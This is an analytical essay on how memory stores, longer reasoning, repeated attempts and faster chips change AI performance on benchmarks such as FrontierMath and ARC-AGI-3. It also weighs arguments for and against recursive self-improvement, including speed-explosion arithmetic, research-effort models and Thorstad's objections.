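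Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and zero for storage would earn nine points for speed, although being unable to retain anything is a much more basic defect than being slow. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system with a total of 90 could still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the separate scores along with the total. Their published scores stop at GPT-5 and don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

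### Searchable stores and agents' notes

A searchable store can raise scores even on tests designed to require reasoning. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, connected models of 8 to 70 billion parameters to a store of web pages, academic papers, educational texts and mathematics. Scores rose by 14% on GPQA (very hard science questions) and 19% on MATH (competition problems). These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would take a model from 50% to 59.5%. The quality of the search also matters. *ReasonIR* (2025) reports that a search model trained for reasoning tasks added 7.1 percentage points on GPQA for a small model.

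Some of the improvement in mathematics may come from finding worked solutions to similar problems. That would be useful, as broad knowledge is for people, but it would not mean the model had become better at working things out. *RAG+* (2025) found that most ways of searching a store improved models' answers to maths questions, but some made the answers worse. Adding examples of how to apply the search results nearly always raised scores. Smaller models had particular trouble with stores organised as networks of related facts, probably because they could not interpret the relations.

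An agent's records of its own work can do more harm. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents on 134 simulated household tasks:

| Memory | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 87% |
| Complete records of earlier runs | 20% | 69% |
| Records adapted to the current task | 81% | 93% |

An agent that once found a cup in a cupboard might copy its old steps and search the same cupboard for an apple. Adapting the records avoided the damage, but agents then did only modestly better than with no memory, and the difference was statistically significant only for the larger model. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), agents built up their memory by practising on tasks they had invented. This improved their results on all the benchmarks, partly by making them more consistent. Three rival methods sometimes made agents perform worse than they did with no memory.

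### Letting a model divide a long input

Zhang and colleagues kept long inputs outside the model's context window. The model is first given only basic information, such as the input's length and opening words. It then writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces and send the pieces to other copies of itself or to a smaller model. For example, to count the questions about geography in a long file, the model can write code that has a smaller model classify each line and then adds up the results.

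| Method, using GPT-5 | Questions about 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Classifying and combining lines (131,000 tokens) | Comparing pairs of lines (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the window | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Input kept outside, no calls to other models | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Same, with calls to a smaller model | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |

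The zero in the first row means only that the documents did not fit in the window. In the other two columns, GPT-5 had room for all of the input. Keeping the input outside the window even lowered its score on classifying lines, unless it could also send pieces to another model. The benefit there came from dividing the work, much as some adults could solve matrix problems once somebody had split them up. Summaries did not help with the pairs task because they leave out details that any comparison might need.

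The method depends on the skill of the model that does the dividing. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, often made errors in its code. When Zhang and colleagues let the copies call further copies, Qwen3-Coder's score on classifying lines dropped from 48 to 26, while GPT-5's stayed about the same.

### Learning to use a memory

Adding a memory store to an already trained model may help little if the model has not learned when to save information or look it up. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared several memory systems on the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The tasks were too long for the model's context window, so software repeatedly cleared the window and the agent had to continue from whatever it had saved. One task consisted of six shopping sessions in which later purchases depended on earlier ones.

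| Success rate | Shopping | Repairing software | Web research | Building AI models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with files | 12% | 11% | 37% | 10% | 17% |
| Untrained, with an added store (Mem0) | 16% | 15% | 38% | 11% | 20% |
| Trained, with special memory tools | 17% | 27% | 28% | 30% | 25% |
| Trained, with summaries | 98% | 20% | 51% | 24% | 48% |
| Trained, with files | 97% | 27% | 56% | 38% | 54% |

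The added store raised the average score by only about 2 points. Training with files raised it by 37, but the trained models had also practised thousands of tasks of the same four kinds, so much of that gain may not have come from memory. It is fairer to compare two models that both had this practice. The model that could keep any number of files averaged 54%, while the one that could save only one short handover file averaged 42%, so the extra memory added about 12 points.

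Luo and colleagues also erased the trained model's saved files partway through its tasks, which cut its success rate by 14 points. This confirms that the model used what it had written. The drop is weaker evidence of how much the memory had added, because a model that has learned to rely on its notes may do worse without them than one that never had any. The model with special memory tools tried to use them in just 53 of 261,941 responses during training. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the tools were unlike anything in its earlier training, whereas it had seen plenty of ordinary file commands.

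In *Memex(RL)* (2026), training an agent to file its experiences under an index and look them up when needed raised its success rate from 24% to 86%. The most text it held in its context window at once fell from about 16,900 tokens to 9,600. Practice at the tasks probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the agent clearly did not need more text in its window to do better.

### Gains beyond tasks that were short of memory

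Most of the largest gains were on tasks that the model could not do well without more memory. An agent that has forgotten what a customer bought yesterday will choose badly however well it reasons, and a model cannot answer questions about documents it cannot read. Better memory removes these failures, which makes the system more useful for many kinds of work. To test whether it also improves reasoning, researchers need problems where the model already has access to the information it needs.

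Zhang and colleagues tested their method on such problems, which were difficult because they required long chains of dependent steps. With the method, GPT-5.2's overall score rose from 39% to 51%, but its score rose from 37% to 93% in chess and fell from 26% to 6% in mathematics. When also given hints on how to divide the problems, it beat the ordinary model in every subject, reaching 99% in chess and 32% in mathematics. The method also let the model run code, so these results cannot isolate the effect of memory. They do show that keeping intermediate results outside the context window is no substitute for knowing how to divide the problem.

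The best evidence for a more general benefit comes from memory that developers build into a model before training. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a huge table of stored information about short sequences of words. An ordinary model has to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" from the separate words, which took six layers of processing in one example. A model with Engram looks up the last two or three tokens in the table and learns during training how much weight to give the result in each context.

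Cheng and colleagues trained models with and without the table on the same text, using the same amount of computation per token. For the first table, they removed some of the model's other parts to keep the total number of parameters the same. The second table was larger and increased the total.

| Test | No table | 5.7 billion parameters in the table | 18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
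| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| Varied reasoning problems | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| Writing short programs | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

Reasoning improved more than trivia recall, which is surprising for a memory upgrade. Cheng and colleagues argue that looking up familiar phrases frees the early layers for harder work. As evidence, they found that the fifth layer of the model with the table resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it. Chess masters get a similar benefit from the chunks they have memorized.

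These gains are broad but small, and they come from one trained model of each kind. Tripling the size of the table added little in mathematics and lowered the programming score, though Cheng and colleagues think the larger model needed more training. In separate experiments, smaller models did best when the table received about a fifth to a quarter of the parameters that are inactive at any given step. With a larger share, the model lost too much of its capacity for processing. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind much of this work, has since put 196 billion parameters of Engram memory into a recent model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

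The table can sit in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than the memory on AI chips. In one test, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%. This supports the idea that memory is cheap for digital minds. But the model learned to reason with the table during training, so the owner of a finished model could not get the same benefit just by buying more memory chips.

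## Giving AI systems more time and speed

The owner of a finished model cannot add an Engram table to it, but can still give it more test-time compute, which is computation used on a problem after training. For example, a model that normally reasons about a proof for an hour could reason for ten hours instead, with later steps building on earlier ones. Alternatively, ten copies could each make a separate one-hour attempt, or faster chips could run the original hour of reasoning in six minutes.

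If the proof is due in ten minutes, only the faster chips help. Without a deadline, faster chips don't change the result, because the model finds the same proof or fails in the same way, only sooner. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can each produce a proof that the model did not find in the original hour.

### Writing out the steps

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can process the whole input in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A model that answers immediately can therefore take only a limited number of steps that depend on earlier ones, however long the question is.

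Suppose a network is given a list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row. A person would follow the instructions one at a time, but the network could save time by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions would take three rounds, and a thousand would take ten. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list while the number of layers stays the same, so any network that has to answer at once should fail on a long enough list.

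A model that writes down the arrangement after every instruction avoids this limit. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass through the layers, so writing a thousand arrangements takes at least a thousand passes in sequence. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how fast its chain grows with the length of the input, n.

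| Length of the chain | Steps if n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 | Only problems that suit shallow parallel computation |
| In proportion to log n | about 10 | Slightly more at most |
| In proportion to n | about 1,000 | Also problems like the cups, which have a fixed number of possible states |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

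With about n² steps, a transformer can work out whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another.

This is the clearest case in which time adds ability, because the same kind of network can solve more problems by taking more steps. But the result assumes that shallow parallel computation cannot track the cups, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal also limit how precisely the network stores numbers, and to show what abilities a chain adds, they assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard layers. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They add that with a large model, the longest chains would probably take too much computation to be practical.

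Training can find suitable weights for the cup problem, at least on a small scale. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version with 60 possible arrangements and up to 128 instructions. The models that wrote a full chain were right every time. Erasing the finished chain before the model answered reduced accuracy to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Models trained without a chain could handle short lists, and those with more layers could handle longer ones, but all of them failed once the lists got long enough. Models also failed when their chain had fewer steps than the list had instructions.

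He and colleagues also proved that a model given filler instead of the chain does no better than the best shallow computation. So besides time, the model needs a memory to carry results from one pass to the next, and the chain provides it.

The same researchers erased the reasoning chains of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about the value of the steps, because a finished chain usually contains the answer, which is erased along with it. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, perhaps because the model could still find the answer.

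The best models can now solve many problems without writing out their steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought, compared with 39% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the question raised Astra's score by 12 points. Those tokens carry no results forward, but they give the model more places to compute in parallel. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani found Astra much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at questions that require several linked facts. These results are consistent with the theorem, which limits a model only when the necessary sequence of steps is too long for its layers.

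Some models may also vary the number of layers they run per token. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. If such a model can loop more often on harder problems, it can take more steps in sequence without writing them out as tokens.

### Repeated attempts

Separate attempts don't build on one another, but they give a model more chances to succeed. If each independent attempt has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of N attempts does so is

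1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With p at zero, no number of attempts helps.

A very small chance of success on each attempt is often close to useless as well. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the research group Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. On average, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, so the model needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. With 20 steps, it needs over 700,000. A model that could check each step before going on would need about 20 tries at single steps for the first problem and 40 for the second.

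An average score does not show how much repetition will help. GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath's 290 main problems, which are very hard questions with answers that a computer can check. If it had a 29% chance on every problem, 32 runs would solve virtually all of them. Epoch AI tried this:

| Runs of GPT-5 | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
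| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

GPT-5 had a good chance of solving some problems and almost no chance of solving others. Epoch AI picked ten that it had never solved and gave it another hundred attempts at each. It solved none of them. Epoch AI guessed from the shrinking gains that the share of problems GPT-5 solved would level off below 50%. The experiment can't show whether the remaining problems were impossible for GPT-5 or whether it was just extremely unlikely to solve them, but the model's owner would have had to pay for a great many attempts either way.

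The same pattern appears in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of such tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard, four independent attempts would have solved 96%. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt, so switching to the better model helped far more than giving the older one three extra attempts.

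All these scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. The testers can check every attempt, but someone with a new problem has to recognise the right answer. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. Choosing one at random gives a 1% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. A checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones will accept about one right answer and five wrong ones, so choosing among those gives about a 17% chance of being right.

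*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because the programming language Lean lets a computer check every step of a formal proof. No program can check a legal argument or a business plan as reliably, so a model that gains a lot from repeated attempts at proofs may gain much less in other fields.

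### Longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much language models gain from longer chains of reasoning. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic trained to reason at length, with the earlier model he assumes it was built on. He divides the improvement into what the new model would have gained with chains of the old length and what it gained from longer ones.

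| Test | Gain at the old length, in points | Gain from longer chains, in points | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice problems for a mathematics olympiad | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the chain's length, so each doubling added about the same number of points. On the first test, the chains were up to 30 times as long, or nearly five doublings, and each doubling added a little under 6 points. Another 28 points would have required chains 900 times the original length. But if the cost of the same work keeps falling fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same budget will pay for two more doublings every year, adding 11 or 12 points on this test until the score nears 100%.

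Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute force can produce much the same steady gain with each doubling of time, so the gain alone cannot show whether a model uses the time intelligently.

Training taught the newer model to make productive use of long chains of reasoning, so most of the gain needed both the training and the extra time. Running the older model for longer would not have been enough. Ord's percentages are mainly useful for understanding costs, since a company pays for training once but for longer chains every time someone uses the model. The percentages cover only one pair of models from one company.

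Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that growth in computation may reflect larger tasks rather than more effort for the same work. Suppose a person charges $50 an hour. One model does an hour of this work for $5, and a later model does ten hours of it for $50. The later model uses ten times as much computation per task, but it still costs a tenth as much as the person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though its charts use made-up data for illustration. A growing bill for computation is therefore poor evidence that models need more time for each unit of work, although this objection does not apply to Ord's comparison, where both models faced the same problems.

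Whether a model can keep its earlier reasoning may matter more than how long it reasons. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to general problem-solving ability by placing a system in an unfamiliar environment where it has to discover the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum effort when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% at a lower effort setting when its reasoning was preserved between requests. The better result also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000, presumably because Astra did not have to redo its earlier reasoning.

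Longer reasoning can make answers worse. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and then keeps rechecking its work. If each recheck corrects 10% of the wrong answers but spoils 5% of the right ones, accuracy falls to 78% after one recheck and eventually settles at 67%. With the same rates, a model that began at 50% would rise to 67%. Whether more checking helps depends on how often the model is right at first and how well it recognises its own mistakes.

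The harm from longer reasoning seems to depend heavily on the task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses tests built to find cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. New tests were needed because accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned. Longer reasoning also did little harm on an older set of tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, so the mistakes that come from too much reasoning seem to differ from those that come with size. Even meaningless extra computation can do harm. Ten counting tokens lowered Astra's score on one strategy test by 14 points, although the same tokens had helped it with mathematics.

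### The same computation, finished sooner

Customers can already pay for speed alone. OpenAI offers a fast mode for Astra that runs up to twice as fast for twice the price. If the computation is otherwise the same, the answers should be no better or worse on average. Specialised chips can also add speed alone by shortening each pass through the model's layers. Quality might drop if an operator shrinks the model or rounds off its numbers to suit a chip, because that changes the computation.

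For the price of one fast answer, a customer could buy two attempts at normal speed, or one attempt with a chain of thought about twice as long. If a hard problem has no deadline, either option is a better use of the money, because fast mode cannot solve anything that normal speed would not.

When a system has a deadline, fast mode can help as much as extra reasoning. In fast mode, a system with 24 hours to find a proof could do reasoning that would take up to 48 hours at normal speed. The benefit is smaller when the model has to wait for something else, such as a slow test of its code.

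A better model can also finish sooner by taking fewer steps. In OpenAI's simulations of office work on a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This improvement gave customers better work in less time, whereas fast mode only reduces the time.

### Computing time and the mathematics results of 2026

FrontierMath's hardest problems, known as Tier 4, resemble research questions. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

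| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Revised |

The two versions are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records corrections to faulty problems and answers, on which even a perfect solver would have lost points. But faulty problems cannot account for most of a rise this large. OpenAI also funded the test and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems. That access does not seem to explain the gains either, at least for GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the rest, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

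Some of the rise came from computing time. The Pro versions spend more computation on each answer, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved as large a share of the problems in one run as GPT-5.4 did in ten runs combined. But extra runs of the older models would not have come close to Astra's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* (2025) reports that a second run of GPT-5 Pro raised its total only from 13% to 17%. The gains from further runs would probably have shrunk, as they did for GPT-5 on the easier tiers.

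First Proof (2026) directly compares time and model quality. The project tests AI systems on research problems and has experts grade the proofs. In October 2026 it gave ten problems to Astra alone and to ProofCouncil, software that calls Astra many times, divides up the work and checks the results.

| System | Solved in the previous round | Solved in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 5, for $117 | 7, for $36 |
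| ProofCouncil | 7, for $3,200 | 9, for $1,888 |

ProofCouncil cost about 50 times as much as Astra alone and solved two more problems. OpenAI's model also solved two more than in the previous round, for less than a third of the cost. A third system, built on the open model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved none. The rounds used different problems, and with so few problems, a difference of two could be luck. But the Kimi system's failure is hard to attribute to luck, and it shows that a large budget did not make up for a weaker model.

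Astra's results without a chain of thought also suggest that the model itself improved. When neither model could write out any reasoning, Astra scored 38 points higher than GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics. Astra's other work doesn't require unusually long chains either. In a programming comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, it tied for first place while using the fewest tokens of any agent.

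A better model may still be using more computation. A larger network does more computation for each token, and a looped one may run its layers many times with no visible sign of it. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, which might reflect either of these or simply what customers will pay. Developers also use huge amounts of computation in training. So the comparisons show that longer chains and more attempts explain only part of the improvement, and other uses of computation may explain some of the rest.

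OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems to try and, in October 2026, released 722 papers on 372 of them. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of these 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing time for each problem with a result.

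Cheap computation helped here by making it possible to try many problems, a benefit that scores on a fixed test would not show. A model that makes progress on one open problem in eleven can still produce hundreds of results if its owner can afford to try thousands. A mathematician who cares about one particular problem benefits much less. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, comes closer to that mathematician's situation. It fixed 68 open problems in advance, set a budget of $300 for each and used Lean to check the proofs. Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Bloom had chosen the problems partly for their difficulty, so the low score does not contradict the hundreds of successes elsewhere.

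Time may have mattered most for the best-known result in OpenAI's release, a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours. OpenAI has not tested the same model on that problem with three hours and then with three hundred, a comparison that would show how much the extra time contributed.

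## Whether the gains can feed on themselves

The last premise of the hardware argument requires a digital mind's gains to lead to further gains. That happens only if the mind applies its ability to designing better computers or better AI. Proving theorems, for example, does not make it any faster. Whether the improvement then keeps accelerating depends on how long each round takes and how much it adds.

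### The speed explosion

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described how faster computers could lead to still faster ones. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion. Suppose engineers need two years of thinking to double the speed of computers. Digital minds then take over the engineering and run on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so the next two years of thinking take one year, the next two take six months, and so on:

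2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many generations of computers would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would eventually end the series, but he thinks human speeds are unlikely to be close to the limit.

The sum assumes that nothing takes time except thinking. Sotala expects the series to continue only until it meets a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers. If building each generation takes a fixed three months, the totals look like this:

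| Generations completed | Speed compared with the start | Total time, thinking only | Total time with manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2.25 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 years | 3.5 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4.0 years | 6.5 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 4.0 years | 9.0 years |

With manufacturing included, the series has no finite end, but growth settles at almost one doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. A fixed delay therefore rules out infinite speed but not very fast growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves more generally that growth cannot become infinite by a particular date unless the time for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero.

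Designing better software avoids the factories but not the delay. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

A speed explosion could also happen without making anyone better at thinking. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, and imagines each generation being 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. After ten generations, such minds would be a thousand times faster but only 2.6 times as intelligent, assuming intelligence can be measured on a scale where "10%" makes sense. If only speed improves, the explosion continues only if more thinking time is always enough to design the next generation of chips. It stops if one generation requires an idea that these minds would never have, however fast they think.

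### Work that does not speed up

Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of extra processors, applies equally to a project in which only the thinking gets faster. If thinking is 80% of the work and runs 100 times faster, the whole project runs

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 4.8 times faster.

A ten-year project would take about two years and one month, because two years of the work would not speed up. Even instantaneous thinking could not make the project more than five times faster.

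This has already happened on a small scale at Anthropic, where AI now writes code so quickly that human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. But the 20% in the example is not fixed. A company can let AI do the reviewing too, or replace a slow step with a different one. Chan and colleagues suggest, for instance, that developers could keep improving a model they have already trained instead of starting another long training run. Amdahl's law gives the limit for one way of working, and faster workers have a strong reason to look for other ways.

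### More researchers and harder ideas

Over many rounds of improvement, two effects compete. Better AI adds to the research effort, while the remaining improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a standard model from economics, which amounts to

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

where A is the quality of AI software, E is the research effort and c is a constant. λ is how strongly extra effort raises the pace, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

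If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β or, as researchers usually put it, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The table uses β = 1 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computation needed for training.

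| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 29 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.75 years |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 11 days | 1.5 years |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Using averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

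The estimates are too uncertain to rely on. Their 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. In that case, the true r is lower.

The average λ is also unusually high, at 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Economists usually assume that they make less than twice as much, because researchers duplicate one another's work. But lowering λ to 1 and keeping r the same only lengthens the tenfold acceleration from one and a half years to about two.

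Doubling the number of copies also probably wouldn't double the effort. One reader of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the singularity* (2025) objected that copies of an AI are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. The reply was that if a company could copy a talented researcher called Ava, the copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader granted that a few copies would help, but answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of Ava's blind spots. The reader seems right. A second Ava may well be worth more than the next-best applicant, but the ten-thousandth is less likely to think of something the others have missed.

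Ord points out that models of this kind describe an explosion in efficiency or labour, not in intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 used the accelerating growth of the world's population to predict that it would be infinite by 2026.

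Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep computer chips improving at a steady rate rose eighteen-fold.

The chip figure changes the arithmetic of the speed explosion surprisingly little. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed about 15% more research than the last. If this trend continued while the researchers' speed doubled with each generation, each generation would take about 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%. The series would end after 4.7 years instead of four. Adding three months of manufacturing to each generation makes a much bigger difference.

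This supports another of Thorstad's objections, that a single slow process can hold up all the others. New hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times faster overnight. He adds that physics also sets limits, since transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits eventually stop any growth, but that doesn't mean it will stop soon. Better software can also get more out of the same transistors.

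Thorstad's last objection, and the one most relevant to memory and speed, is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

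Longer reasoning has similarly given language models about the same number of points for each doubling of its length. But whether an improvement looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a program that gains 100 points a year is improving its odds exponentially. Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much better the program would be at designing its successor, which is what the feedback premise depends on.

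Chalmers tries to fill this gap by assuming that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. He suggests that there was a fairly small difference in intelligence between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have done his work, so general intelligence is not the same as skill at designing machines. He adds that an example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is poor evidence about later rounds.

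Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to such criticism by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. That seems a fair answer to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence, since growth that levels off after a few years could still take AI far beyond human ability.

AI progress has not slowed recently, even though new ideas may be getting harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The change roughly coincided with the first models trained to reason at length. This shows that a new method can outweigh diminishing returns for a while, but it doesn't show that AI was speeding up its own development.

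### Chips for experiments

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the AI that does the thinking. If better thinking can replace experiments, a company with many more researchers could manage with the chips it has. If not, most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer that question using spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing got cheaper relative to staff, the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this shift gives the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing and labour replace each other. Extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips if the elasticity is above 1, but soon cannot if it is below 1.

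| What Whitfill and Wu count as the research input | Elasticity | Implication for software-only gains |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 2.58 | An explosion is possible |
| Experiments near the size of the leading models | −0.10 (in effect zero) | Extra researchers add almost nothing |

In an analysis that counts experiments near the size of the leading models, more efficient software does not relieve the shortage of computing power. Each experiment of a given size needs less computing power, but the leading models grow to match, so a company can still run only as many full-sized experiments as before.

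The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had to assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The practical question is how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve these predictions.

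### Fast and slow companies

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question by imagining slower researchers as well as faster ones. Their three companies have the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
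| Quality of staff | All at today's median | The usual mixture | All among the world's best |

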